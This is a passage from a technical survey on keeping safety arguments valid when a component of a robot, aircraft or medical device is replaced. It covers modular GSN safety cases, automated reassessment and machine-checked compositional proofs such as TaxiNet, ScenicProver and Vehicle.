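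Partitioning does not block the other two routes. It can't stop a misleading "flaps extended" signal from reaching the programs that use it, or keep a reverser door away from an engine's exhaust. It also depends on a configuration that specifies what each program may use. On an aircraft, this configuration can be hundreds of thousands of lines long. If a replacement needs more processor time, someone has to change the configuration and check the change.

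### Repeating the hazard analysis

Engineers look for the remaining hazards by analyzing the whole system, and they need to look again after a replacement. Fleming and Leveson use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). For each command a controller can give, analysts ask whether an accident could follow if the controller:

- doesn't give it when it's needed
- gives it when it's unsafe
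- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it too long

Analysts then look for causes, including a controller having incorrect information about the machine's state. Fleming and Leveson add a list of every quantity that more than one controller uses, and compare what it means in each one. This comparison reveals the flap problem, even though the thrust reverser's controller and the cockpit display exchange no data.

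After a change, analysts identify which assumptions in the old analysis no longer hold and redo only the parts that depended on them. Fleming and Leveson try this by redefining "extended" as having reached the first fixed position. This solves the crew's problem but not the reverser's, and they conclude that the aircraft needs more than one flap signal. The demonstration is convincing but small, covering three aircraft functions analyzed by hand. The method also depends on a thorough original analysis, because analysts can't recheck an assumption that was left out.

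### Assumptions nobody wrote down

A system with both partitioning and hazard analysis can still fail because of something nobody considered. Rushby describes how this can happen even when every component is verified. Engineers prove one property of components A and B together and another of A and C, but some behavior of C disturbs the interaction between A and B.

The hospital robot from the doorway example could fail this way if a new battery manager protected the charge by limiting motor current when the battery was low. This would reduce the robot's acceleration as much as the gentler controller did. The battery manager would meet its own contract, which covers only charge, but the robot could now hit the doorpost. Similarly, the first Ariane 5 was lost partly because software reused from an earlier rocket relied on an unrecorded assumption about speed.

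Software can help find such assumptions. Rushby built an abstract model of the self-checking pair and started with no assumptions. A program searched for any case in which the pair gave a wrong answer without raising an alarm. Rushby added an assumption that excluded the case it found, then ran the search again. With four assumptions added, the program could prove that the pair worked.

In one easily overlooked case, a faulty connection sent the processors two different wrong inputs that happened to produce the same output. A simpler model in which each processor added 1 to its input would have excluded this case, because different inputs would always give different outputs. The fix was for the processors to send their inputs to the checker along with their results.

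The search can find only failures that the model allows. Rushby modeled the checker as perfect, so no search of that model could have found a faulty checker. Similarly, a search of a model that included only Concorde's tires and the runway could not have found a punctured fuel tank.

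## Safety arguments divided into modules

Contracts and error bounds support claims about components, and a hazard analysis supports claims about the whole machine. A safety case has to combine these claims into one argument. If engineers write it as a single continuous document, replacing a component casts doubt on all of it, because nobody can be sure which pages depended on the old component. Engineers usually address this by dividing the argument into modules that roughly match the components and recording how each module relies on the others.

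### How engineers draw a safety argument

Many safety engineers use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents an argument as a tree of labeled boxes. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how the engineers split a goal into smaller ones. A solution is evidence at the bottom of a branch, and a context box records the conditions under which a goal applies. Assumptions and justifications have their own boxes, and a small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished.

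In this notation, the delivery robot's 30-centimeter argument might start like this:

- Goal: The robot never comes within 30 centimeters of a person standing on the sidewalk.
  - Context: Dry pavement, speeds up to 1.5 meters per second.
  - Strategy: Subtract the controller's tracking error from the planner's clearance.
    - Goal: Perception reports every person standing within 6 meters. Solution: detector test report.
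    - Goal: Paths stay at least 50 centimeters from every reported person. Solution: planner tests.
    - Goal: The robot stays within 20 centimeters of its path. Solution: controller tests.

The notation makes the structure visible but doesn't check the reasoning. People still have to judge whether three test reports are enough.

### Public goals, away goals and contracts

In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) extended GSN for aircraft on which many programs share the same computers. A safety case covering every possible arrangement of programs would be far too expensive, and one covering a single arrangement would have to be replaced after every change. Kelly proposed giving each part of the system its own module of argument.

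Some of a module's goals are public, which means other modules can rely on them, and the rest are private. When a module's argument depends on a claim that another module supports, it includes an "away goal", a box that repeats the claim and names that other module. For example, the planner's module would have an away goal for "Perception reports every person standing within 6 meters", with a reference to the perception module.

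Joining two modules takes three steps:

1. Match the goals that one module leaves unsupported with the public goals of the other.
2. Check that the two modules' evidence and context are consistent.
3. Check that every away goal refers to a goal that exists.

The engineers then write a contract that lists the goals they matched, the evidence and context they found consistent, and the references they resolved. It plays the same role as a contract between components, but the claims it connects are written in ordinary language, so people have to decide whether two claims match.

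Kelly admits that the consistency check is easy to state but hard to do. One module might assume that two parts fail independently, while a system model in another module shows that one depends on the other. To make such conflicts visible, a module's interface has to list all its evidence and context, including items deep in the private argument. Engineers who change a private assumption therefore have to disclose it, although they can rewrite a private goal without telling anyone.

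Two modules may also support each other. Kelly points out that this isn't necessarily circular, because the references may concern separate branches of the argument. If they concern the same branch, as with the planner and controller that relied on each other, the argument still needs something like induction over time.

### A new perception module in the delivery robot

Suppose the robot's safety case has six modules, one each for the whole robot, perception, the planner, the controller, the platform and interactions. The platform module contains the argument for partitioning. The interactions module covers the data that programs exchange on purpose. One of its public goals is that the planner never uses a list of people based on an image more than 0.3 seconds old.

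The company buys a new pedestrian detector from another supplier and keeps the same camera. Engineers have to reopen everything in the perception module that describes the old network, including its test results, training data and known weaknesses. The public goal remains a requirement, but nothing supports it until they have new results. The camera's calibration tests and the test scenarios still apply, though someone should check whether the scenarios cover the new network's likely weaknesses as well as the old one's.

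The engineers then compare the context. Suppose the old tests ran until dusk, as the deliveries do, but the supplier tested the new detector only in full daylight. The perception module now conflicts with the module for the whole robot. The company can test the new detector at dusk or stop deliveries earlier, but whoever is responsible for the robot's operating conditions must agree to the earlier stop.

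Once the context is settled, the remaining work depends on how the detector affects the other programs. Kelly distinguishes three kinds of change, and buying the same detector could lead to any of them: local changes, which affect one module; non-local changes, which affect several; and architectural changes, which can affect most of them.

The old detector took 0.1 seconds to process an image and sent 10 lists a second, so the planner's data was never more than 0.2 seconds old. If the new detector has the same timing and fits in the same memory, the change is local. But the contracts with other modules cite the old test report as evidence, so the owners of those modules should confirm that the new report is consistent with their own evidence.

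Now suppose the new detector takes 0.08 seconds to process its data but sends only 5 lists a second. The data can then be 0.28 seconds old, so the engineers have to redo the calculation in the interactions module. The 0.3-second goal still holds, so the planner's module needs no revision. If processing took 0.15 seconds, the data could be 0.35 seconds old and the goal would fail. The engineers would then have to revise the planner's module too, because the robot can travel 52.5 centimeters in that time and the planner's argument allows for only 45.

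The change is architectural if the new network is too big for its reserved memory and the engineers let all the programs share one pool instead. Any program might then disturb any other, so the platform module loses its main claim and every module that relied on it is in doubt. Kelly's example of an architectural change is also a change to memory management, which could affect even the claim at the top of the argument.

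| Module | Same timing and memory | Data up to 0.28 s old | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Revise | Revise | Revise |
| Interactions | Keep | Revise | Revise |
| Platform | Keep | Keep | Revise |
| Planner | Keep | Keep | Recheck |
| Controller | Keep | Keep | Recheck |
| Whole robot | Keep | Keep | Recheck |
| Who must agree | Perception team and owners of modules that rely on it | Also the owner of the interactions module | Every module's owner |

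Kelly recommends that goals shared between modules describe the result and not the means of achieving it. If the planner's module had relied on "The laser scanner detects every person", a switch to a better camera-based detector would break the argument. Shared goals should also require only what the other module needs. If the planner needs 6 meters of warning, a goal of 10 meters would rule out detectors that are good enough.

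### Where to draw the boundaries

Kelly recommends listing the changes likely over a system's life and checking how each would affect the proposed modules before settling on them. In an example for shared aircraft computers, modifying one application means revising its module and leaving the other 13 alone. Adding an application means writing one new module and revising two, with 12 unaffected. These counts are illustrative, not measured, and they assume the revised modules keep their interfaces. Few modules need to change because arguments that don't depend on the installed applications, such as the one for partitioning, have their own modules. Bate and Kelly stress that this works only if the designers built the necessary separation into the computer.

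By the same reasoning, a company that retrains its detector every month but keeps its cameras for years should put the detector and the camera in separate modules, and connect the modules through a public goal about image quality.

Another of Kelly's principles is that module boundaries should match the division of labor, so that everyone knows who is responsible for what. This is sensible, but it can conflict with isolating change. If one department builds both perception and planning and writes a single module for them, the two arguments have no agreed interface. The department then has no documented basis for leaving the planner's argument unchanged each time it retrains the detector.

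The opposite problem arises when several departments share responsibility for one claim. Kelly warns in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* of safety objectives "falling down the cracks" because each team assumes another is dealing with them. For example, the robot's hardware team might assume the software detects a dirty lens, while the software team assumes the hardware keeps the lens clean. Each module would look complete, and a replacement detector that works less well with a dirty lens would pass every check in its own module.

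It's probably better to base module boundaries on expected changes than to have one module per hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian or tipping over. Kelly thinks dividing the argument by hazard makes safety easier to understand but may be hard to achieve unless the company also organizes its teams that way. It also makes components awkward to replace, since a detector would appear in the argument for almost every hazard. It's probably also better to give each module one named owner, even when the module crosses departments. The interactions module especially needs an owner, because no component team will naturally take responsibility for it.

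### Arguments that change during operation

Some machines change their own configuration while running. If a factory robot's distance sensor fails, the robot might use readings from another robot, and engineers would have no time to reconnect the modules of the safety argument by hand.

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed one solution, conditional safety certificates (ConSerts). A component's certificate contains several possible guarantees, each with conditions that software can check. Some conditions are guarantees that other components must provide, and others are facts about the current situation. The delivery robot's planner might guarantee safe driving at 1.5 meters per second if perception guarantees detection at 6 meters, but only at 0.5 meters per second if perception guarantees detection at 2 meters. Engineers do the safety reasoning in advance, so when a component joins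 or leaves, the machine only has to evaluate the conditions, working upward through the certificates, to determine what it can still guarantee.

Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues (2022), in *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, propose rebuilding the modular argument itself. In their example, two transport robots in a factory can each map obstacles with three services: a distance sensor, an obstacle detector and a map generator. Each service has a module that uses a fault tree analysis to support the claim that the service's failure rate is low enough. A higher module adds the three rates and compares the total with a limit. If one robot switches to the other's sensor, the away goal in its safety argument is redirected to the module for that sensor, and the software repeats the calculation.

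Suppose the limit is 8 failures per million hours and the three services have rates of 1, 2 and 3. Their total of 6 is acceptable. Replacing the sensor, whose rate is 1, with a borrowed one whose rate is 5 raises the total to 10, so the software must reject that configuration. A complete argument would also include the failure rate of the link between the robots.

The software can only combine what engineers have prepared. At design time, they need:

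- a module, with evidence, for every service that might take part
- an argument template for each kind of combination, including the rule for calculating its guarantee
- links between modules and services, so that the software can find the right module
- assumptions and guarantees in a form that software can compare
- a safe response for when no combination passes

Mirzaei and colleagues assume that reconfiguration doesn't affect the evidence for an individual service. This is a strong assumption, since a sensor on another robot has a different view of the floor.

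Mirzaei and colleagues built the design-time part in an engineering tool called FASTEN and described how the evaluation during operation would work. They left formal contracts between the modules and automatic compatibility checks to future work. They count 20 possible configurations by choosing any three of the six services, but this includes useless sets, such as two distance sensors and no map generator. Only 8 configurations have one service of each kind. Engineers could easily check 8 arguments by hand in advance, but Mirzaei and colleagues are right that a large fleet could have thousands.

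### Reassessing an argument automatically

More ordinarily, engineers change a design and want software to find the affected parts of the argument, which is a middle case between updates by hand and updates during operation. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) does this for whole families of related products, such as the same robot sold with several different detectors.

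Murphy and colleagues' method labels each part of the argument "reuse" if it still holds, "revise" if it doesn't, and "recheck" if the software can't determine which. A first pass works down from the top goal and checks whether each strategy still covers everything it should. A second pass works up from the evidence and gives each goal the worst label among its strategy and the goals below it, with "revise" the worst and "reuse" the best. Each label also specifies which products it applies to. Murphy and colleagues prove that every product gets the same result as it would if the software analyzed it alone.

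They demonstrated the method on part of a safety case for drug infusion pumps, which argued that a pump never delivers a dose immediately after an alarm. The family started with 20 versions and grew to 25 when they added programmable infusion, which also introduced a new alarm. They also let pumps with a display show past infusions. The software produced three results:

| Pumps | Result |
|---|---|
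| Existing versions without a display | Reuse the whole argument |
| Existing versions with a display | Recheck the proofs about alarms |
| New versions with programmable infusion | Revise the argument to cover them and the new alarm |

The display result shows how cautious the method is. Showing a patient's history seems unlikely to affect what happens after an alarm, but the software could confirm this only by rerunning the proof. A computer proof may take little effort to rerun, whereas rechecking a perception module could take weeks of road tests.

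The method also depends on engineers building the argument from formal templates. If they wrote a strategy by hand, the software marks it and everything beneath it "recheck", so the method would help little with most of a conventional safety case. Murphy and colleagues designed the example themselves and say the method needs trials with safety engineers in industry.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler tool that updates the argument when a proof result changes. An engineer writes the required properties in a file. When the engineer saves it, the tool runs PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a model, and generates a GSN argument with one goal and one result for each property. The paper applies the tool to a model of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear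 store, slows down when radiation is high and stops when it is critical.

This prevents copying errors, but it is not yet well suited to component replacement. As described, the tool responds to changes in the property file but not to changes in the model of the robot. Replacing a component usually changes the model but not the required properties, so the engineer would have to start the update manually. Abeywickrama and colleagues also used a second verification program and linked its results to the argument by hand. They have not yet built the parts of their framework that would monitor the robot in operation and manage later changes.

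The example also shows why someone still has to read the generated goals. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode, but the formula only requires that, at some point, radiation is at the warning level while the robot is in that mode. A robot that responded correctly once and ignored the next warning would satisfy it. Murphy and colleagues' proof template includes a separate goal that the formula correctly expresses the requirement, which would prompt an expert to check for this kind of mistake.

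Learned components from outside suppliers present another difficulty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier may update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume that the approved configuration stays fixed. The vision-language model that the sidewalk robot consulted over a mobile network could be replaced this way without anyone touching the robot. The paper offers reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, including a pattern for systems that keep changing, and proposes linking claims to continuous measurements. Its case study is a system for evaluating government tenders, so it provides little evidence about moving machines.

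### When a reused module no longer fits

Engineers reuse a safety argument module because its evidence already exists, but that evidence may not justify the same confidence in a new setting. A detector that performed well for a year on a quiet campus might perform much worse outside a school, where people are shorter and move in groups. Its safety argument module would still contain a long test report and an assessor's approval. Kelly cites Ariane 5 as a reason to list all of a module's context in its interface.

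Kelly also recommends against restricting the context unnecessarily, because modules with narrow contexts are harder to combine. If one module assumes temperatures of 10 to 20 degrees and another assumes 20 to 30, they conflict. An author under pressure to make a module reusable could write "10 to 30 degrees", which would remove the conflict from the interface, but the evidence would still cover only the original range. Kelly compares a module with a broad context to a power adaptor qualified for 110 to 250 volts. Like the adaptor, the module needs to be tested across the whole range it claims.

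Bought-in components make the problem worse, because the supplier doesn't know where the customer will use them. Kelly describes suppliers that sell "certification packs" of raw evidence, which leave the customer to build the safety argument. A partial safety case is more useful. It supports the claims that customers are likely to need and states the context and evidence for each, but makes no claim about the safety of the customer's system. A European railway standard similarly distinguishes safety cases for a product in general, a class of applications and a specific installation. For a pedestrian detector, these might cover its miss rate on a defined set of tests, its use on slow sidewalk robots, and its use on one campus.

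Reusing a module can distort the safety argument, even when the module is well documented. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) discusses a warning from other researchers that teams who collect evidence before they structure the argument tend to build the argument around that evidence. A reused module encourages this because its evidence is available from the start. A simple precaution is to write down what the new system needs from the detector before reading the supplier's documentation.

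The remaining protection is to keep checking the claims after deployment. In an example from Loba and colleagues, automated trucks aren't allowed to drive in heavy snow, so their safety argument includes a claim that the trucks detect it correctly. The company monitors how often the trucks miss heavy snow. It would need another source of data, such as weather records, because the trucks can't record snowfall they fail to detect.

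If the miss rate exceeds its threshold, the company investigates the cause. It may find that the assumptions behind the threshold were wrong and recalculate it. Recalculating is the cheaper option, so someone other than the project's manager should probably have to approve it. If the trucks really are failing to detect heavy snow, they are driving in conditions they weren't designed for, and changing the threshold won't fix that. The company then has to change the sensors or restrict where the trucks may drive, and revise the argument to match.

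## Machine-checked case studies of compositional verification

After a replacement, engineers can keep a module of the safety argument only if its evidence still holds. Machine-checked proofs should be the easiest evidence to keep, because their assumptions are explicit and a computer can recheck them with little effort. Several groups have proved properties of aircraft, cars and medical devices one part at a time. Many of their theorems cover every component that meets a given contract, including ones nobody has built yet. But none of these groups reports replacing a component in a working machine and reusing the proof. The closest case is a calculation for one safety monitor paired with two versions of a neural network.

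### AGREE and the Little Bird helicopter

The avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota developed AGREE, the Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment, for conventional software. *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2016) explains that engineers describe the system's architecture in a standard modeling language and attach a contract to each component. AGREE then checks that the contracts fit together and imply the system's contract. It does this with a model checker, a program that searches a model for violations of a property, using induction over time steps. Other tools check that each component meets its contract.

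One case study examined the controller of a drug infusion pump, which had separate components for the flow rate, the alarms, the thresholds and the total volume infused. Checking the pump in parts took 4 minutes 33 seconds, while checking it as a single model took more than an hour and proved only 12 of the 19 properties. The analysis took less than a second to find a counterexample to a requirement that the flow stop when the drug reservoir is empty.

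AGREE can also export a component's contract to Simulink, the design tool in which engineers had modeled the pump's components. In principle, a team with a new alarm component could check it there against the old contract without redoing the rest of the proof, though Cofer and colleagues don't report anyone doing this. They found that some system requirements couldn't be divided among components because they contained details of low-level specifications. A requirement like that would probably need rewriting whenever the component changed. For some components, the analysis showed that no implementation could meet the requirements.

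Rockwell Collins also used AGREE on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter in HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. The helicopter's mission software ran on seL4, a small operating system kernel that provides partitioning. seL4's developers had proved that its code matches its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and does not need to be repeated when a program running on the kernel changes.

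A red team of professional hackers then attacked the helicopter. They started with control of one part of its computer system and had six weeks, but they couldn't break out of that part to disrupt the flight. This is useful evidence about replacement, because a program under an attacker's control is about the worst replacement anyone could install. However, only one team ran the test, for a limited time, and it covers only interference that partitioning can stop.

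### Does dividing a system make it easier to check?

Checking the pump in parts was much faster, but people had chosen the parts and written the contracts. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke studied whether dividing a system still helps when a computer finds the assumptions, first in a 2006 conference paper and then in *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008).

Three components with 1,000 states each can have a billion combined states, and a model checker may have to search them all. Checking the components separately avoids this, but each check needs an assumption about the other components. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou, Cobleigh and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that finds these assumptions automatically. The program starts with a rough assumption and uses counterexamples to make it more precise.

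Cobleigh and colleagues tried every way of dividing each of their example systems in two, using two verification tools. A system with ten parts can be divided in 511 ways, so the test was thorough. They then made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. Checking the two parts separately handled a larger system than checking the whole at once in only a few cases, and then only one a few sizes larger. They called the result discouraging, though preliminary.

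Some newer automated methods try to keep an assumption small by including only the signals it needs, and *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) applies the approach to finding inductive invariants, which are properties that every step of a system preserves. None of the newer case studies below repeats the comparison over all possible divisions, so they don't overturn its result. The reason for dividing systems has changed, however. In 2008 the alternative was to check the whole system at once, but that is often impractical when one component is a large neural network that processes camera images.

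### Why a camera image is hard to specify

A contract for brakes can specify a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, but a contract for a pedestrian detector would have to require it to report a person whenever the image shows one, and nobody can define mathematically which images do. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) point out in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that a color image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values. Labeled examples cover almost none of them, and a change too small for a person to notice can alter a network's output.

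One proposal was to write the image-classifying network's contract only for images near known examples. For example, a car might have to stop within 3 seconds of a traffic light turning red. The braking system's contract covers what happens after the network reports red. For the network's contract, software groups similar training images that have the same label, and a solver tries to prove that every image within a certain distance of a group's center gets that label. The contract covers only the regions where the proof succeeds. A monitor has to put the car into a safe mode when an image falls outside those regions.

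An earlier application of this approach, to a network for avoiding collisions between drones, proved 177 input regions safe. In 125 of these the network always gave the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gave certain kinds of wrong advice. But that network takes only five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so the result is little evidence that the approach works for networks that process camera images. A replacement network would also need new proofs for every region, and its safe regions might be smaller or in different places.

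### What an airplane needs from its camera

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoided describing images by leaving out the camera and the network and calculating what the rest of the system needs from them.

Boeing's experimental system keeps an airplane on the center line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the airplane's heading and its distance from the center line from a camera image. The controller then steers the airplane straight, left or right. The airplane must stay within 8 meters of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

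The calculation allows the network to report any estimate. Software finds every state of the controller and airplane model that leads to a violation no matter what the network reports next, then works backward to find which estimates lead to those states. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption. The system is safe with a given network exactly when the network meets this assumption, so the assumption is the counterpart of the quotient in contract algebra.

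The resulting requirement can tolerate some wrong estimates. In the simplest version, the model divides both position and heading into left, middle and right, giving nine possible estimates. If the airplane is to the right of the line and pointing right, the controller must turn left. Three estimates make it do so: the correct one, "right of the line, pointing straight" and "near the line, pointing right". The network can therefore be off by one category in either position or heading, but not both. A developer could train and test a replacement against this requirement, which is easier to meet than perfect accuracy.

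The assumptions also stayed small. With nine possible estimates, the controller and airplane model had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 303 possible estimates, they had 92,709 and 301 states, respectively, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Păsăreanu and colleagues couldn't prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, so they turned the assumption into a monitor that aborts the run when a sequence of estimates stops being safe. The monitor can't use the airplane's true position, because only the network estimates it, so the monitor has to be stricter than the full assumption.

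They then calculated how often the monitor would intervene with two versions of the network, one more accurate than the other. As in a Simplex system, engineers could replace the network without redoing the safety proof. The less accurate network triggered the monitor sooner, though over a long enough run the probability of an abort approached 1 for both.

### Using measured error rates instead

A monitor that eventually stops every run is of limited use, so developers may prefer to know how likely an accident is. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) represented the camera and TaxiNet by a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. For example, of 7,035 images taken while the airplane pointed roughly straight, the network classified 67.5 percent as straight, 30.4 percent as left and 2.1 percent as right. The PRISM model checker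 combined these rates with the controller and airplane model to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

This method makes it easy to evaluate a new network. Developers run the network on the same images, replace the table and repeat a calculation that takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The calculation is much slower when it accounts for uncertainty in the measured rates, and the software could finish it within two hours only for runs of four steps.

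The table can also show errors that a summary misses. It lists eight images where TaxiNet mistook a position left of the line for one on the right or vice versa, although the paper states that this never happens. TaxiNet also classified 211 of the 1,972 right-pointing images as left-pointing.

The method assumes that the test images represent the conditions the airplane will meet. It also assumes that errors are independent, although two images taken moments apart are nearly identical and will probably produce the same error. This matters most for an added check that rejects images the network is likely to misread. About 18 percent of images fail the check, and the system aborts after ten failures in a row. If the failures were independent, that would happen about once in 30 million attempts, but a dirty lens could cause ten in a row on any day.

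### ScenicProver: adding up tests and proofs

The taxiing studies kept proofs and measured error rates separate. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines several kinds of evidence in one safety argument. Engineers can support a contract with a proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or with simulation tests, which give a minimum probability that the contract holds and a level of confidence in that minimum. They can also assume that a contract holds, for instance because a manufacturer guarantees it.

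The rule for combining two contracts is cautious. If perception meets its contract in at least 95.59 percent of runs and the brakes meet theirs in at least 99 percent, both do so in at least:

95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59 percent

This holds even if the failures never coincide, so the two components don't have to fail independently. It does assume that the two pieces of evidence are independent, so their confidence levels multiply. Two results with 99.9 percent confidence each give about 99.8 percent for the combination.

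These figures come from the first case study, a simulated car that must stay more than 5 meters behind the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle reading. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 10 centimeters if the car in front is at least 1.8 meters wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When two of the three readings are within 10 centimeters of the true distance, the middle one must be too, so a proof can cover the scenes that meet both manufacturers' conditions. Those were 35 percent of the scenes, and simulations covered the rest.

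The second case study was a simulated drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It had to stay at least 1 meter from the wall and the floor, and approach them when it was far away.

| Eight hours of testing | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes covered by proof | 35% | 53% |
| Minimum success rate, testing all scenes | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Minimum success rate, testing only the other scenes | 94.59% | 99.81% |
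| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The drone never failed in either set of tests, so the minimum depends only on the number of scenes. The second method simulated 1,738 scenes and counted another 1,980 as successes because the proof covered them.

Vin and colleagues' two counts of the car's perception failures disagree. With the proof, they counted 197 failures in 5,519 scenes, or 3.6 percent. When they tested scenes of every kind, they counted 220 in 3,594, or 6.1 percent. The two rates should be about the same, because they describe the same perception system and the same mix of scenes, and the gap is too large to be chance. A possible explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes broke the guarantee that the proof assumes. If so, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to some of the scenes that the tool counted as successes. The 94.59 percent is best read as conditional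 on the sensor guarantees.

People wrote the car's Lean proofs by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, although the two systems were about equally complex. Engineers don't have to trust Claude Code to write correct proofs, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs.

Nobody replaced a component in either study. Vin and colleagues argue that after a change, only the changed components need new tests or proofs. This is true of the proofs, but test results are harder to reuse. A simulation runs the car as a whole, so the success rate measured for perception depends on where the controller drives. With a new controller that follows more closely, the sensors would record different scenes, and the old success rate might not apply. The drone's tests covered the whole drone, so any change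 would require rerunning them all.

### Vehicle: a proof for every network that meets the contract

Some neural networks are small enough for a solver to prove that they meet their contracts. That proof is hard to connect to the proof about the rest of the machine, because the two use different software. Vehicle is a language for writing the network's contract once and translating it for both programs. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle to work with the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Vehicle can also use the contract to train the network.

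Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each time step, a network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position and chooses a change in sideways velocity. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, the sensor is off by at most 0.25, and the car must stay within 3 units of the center of the road. The network's contract says that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, its output must be within 1.25 of:

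previous reading − 2 × current reading

Substituting this into the car's equations of motion cancels the position and velocity terms, which leaves:

next position = change in wind − 2 × current sensor error + previous sensor error + network's deviation

The largest possible value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3, so the car stays on the road. The next sensor reading is at most 3.25, which is within the range the contract covers, so the same argument applies to the next step. By induction, the car never leaves the road. Tools that analyze the network and the car together can usually prove this only for a limited number of steps.

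To replace the network, engineers only have to run the solver, Marabou, on the new one. Replacing the sensor is harder. With a sensor error of up to 0.3, the sum would be 3.15, so the network's deviation would have to be at most 1.1 for all readings up to 3.3. The existing network might meet this requirement, but its old proof wouldn't show that.

Vehicle also guards against installing a new network and still citing the old proof. It stores a fingerprint of the network file that Marabou checked, and the Agda and Rocq versions can use this record when checking the system proof. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't yet have this feature. In all four, the theorem prover assumes the network's contract, so engineers have to trust Vehicle and Marabou as well as the prover.

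Daggitt and colleagues also verified a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, whose concentration changes continuously between doses. The network's contract requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceed a safe limit. They trained a network with two hidden layers to meet the contract and used Marabou to prove that it does. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines then showed that the concentration always stays below the limit, provided that each dose peaks before the next is given. However, a network that never gave any antibiotic would also meet the contract, so a hospital that replaced the network would need separate evidence that the new one treats infections.

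### Models and machines

Like any proofs, these cover only models, which can leave things out. In the taxiing monitor's model, for example, an airplane that starts on the center line, points straight and keeps going straight stays on the line forever. The monitor therefore accepts an endless series of "on the line, pointing straight" reports, even though a camera frozen on its first image might produce the same series.

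But the simplest model counts any heading within about 11.7 degrees of the line as straight. A real airplane pointing 10 degrees to one side would leave the taxiway after about 46 meters, and the monitor would accept every report until then. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed with PRISM that the monitored system is safe, but they used an equivalent model, so this check couldn't have found the problem. Dividing headings more finely would reduce the problem, and a test on a real taxiway would probably reveal it.

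ScenicProver's test results are also about a model, the simulator. Its car proof assumes that neither car exceeds 5.4 meters per second (about 19 kilometers per hour). The vancomycin proof treats the body as a single container of blood.

A proof makes some of the remaining work easier to plan. For the car in the crosswind, engineers can measure whether gusts really change by at most 1 unit per step and whether the sensor error stays below 0.25, and they can repeat the second measurement when they replace the sensor. They also need to test the equations of motion, which assume that the car's velocity changes by exactly the amount the network outputs. This might not be true with a new steering motor.

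## Experiments that replace one component at a time

Some researchers, working mostly in simulation, have replaced one component of a running system while holding most of the system fixed, then measured what changed. Damera and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the theory. They used the quotient to calculate what a missing robot controller must do, then tested controllers chosen with and without the quotient.

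### A warehouse robot with a missing controller

The simulated robot drives a 12-meter route to a dock while a worker crosses in front of it. The simulator times the worker's walk so that the two will meet unless the robot gives way. The robot must stay at least 0.40 meters from the worker, never exceed 0.5 meters per second, and stop within 10 centimeters of the dock in at most 90 seconds. Perception, localization and the drive stay fixed. The missing component is the local controller, which turns the planned path and the sensor data into a speed and a turning rate 20 times a second.

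Each fixed component keeps its promises only if the controller turns slowly enough:

- Perception needs at most 0.8 radians per second (about 46 degrees) while a person is in view, because otherwise the camera image and the laser scan don't line up.
- Localization needs at most 1.0 radian per second during the 2 seconds before each stop.
- The drive needs at most 1.0 radian per second, the limit of what it can follow.

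None of these limits is part of the robot's mission. The fixed components also have tolerances. For example, perception's report of the worker's position can be 0.40 seconds old and overstate the clearance by 0.30 meters.

Damera and colleagues specified the missing controller in three ways. The derived requirement is the quotient, tightened so it refers only to signals the controller receives. It includes the three turning limits and a margin for the tolerances. The mission-only requirement assumes every report is exact and current, and omits the turning limits. The natural-language task lists all the limits and tolerances but leaves the designer to work out the margin.

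The margin makes a large difference. Under the derived requirement, the reported clearance must be at least:

0.74 + (robot's speed + 1.5) × time since the report

The 0.74 meters is the sum of the required 0.40, perception's error of 0.30 and two tolerances of 0.02 each. The 1.5 is the maximum speed, in meters per second, at which any part of the worker's body, including a swinging arm, can approach. The time runs until the controller's next step, so it can reach about 0.45 seconds. At full speed, the robot therefore needs a reported clearance of 1.64 meters, compared with 0.40 under the mission-only requirement.

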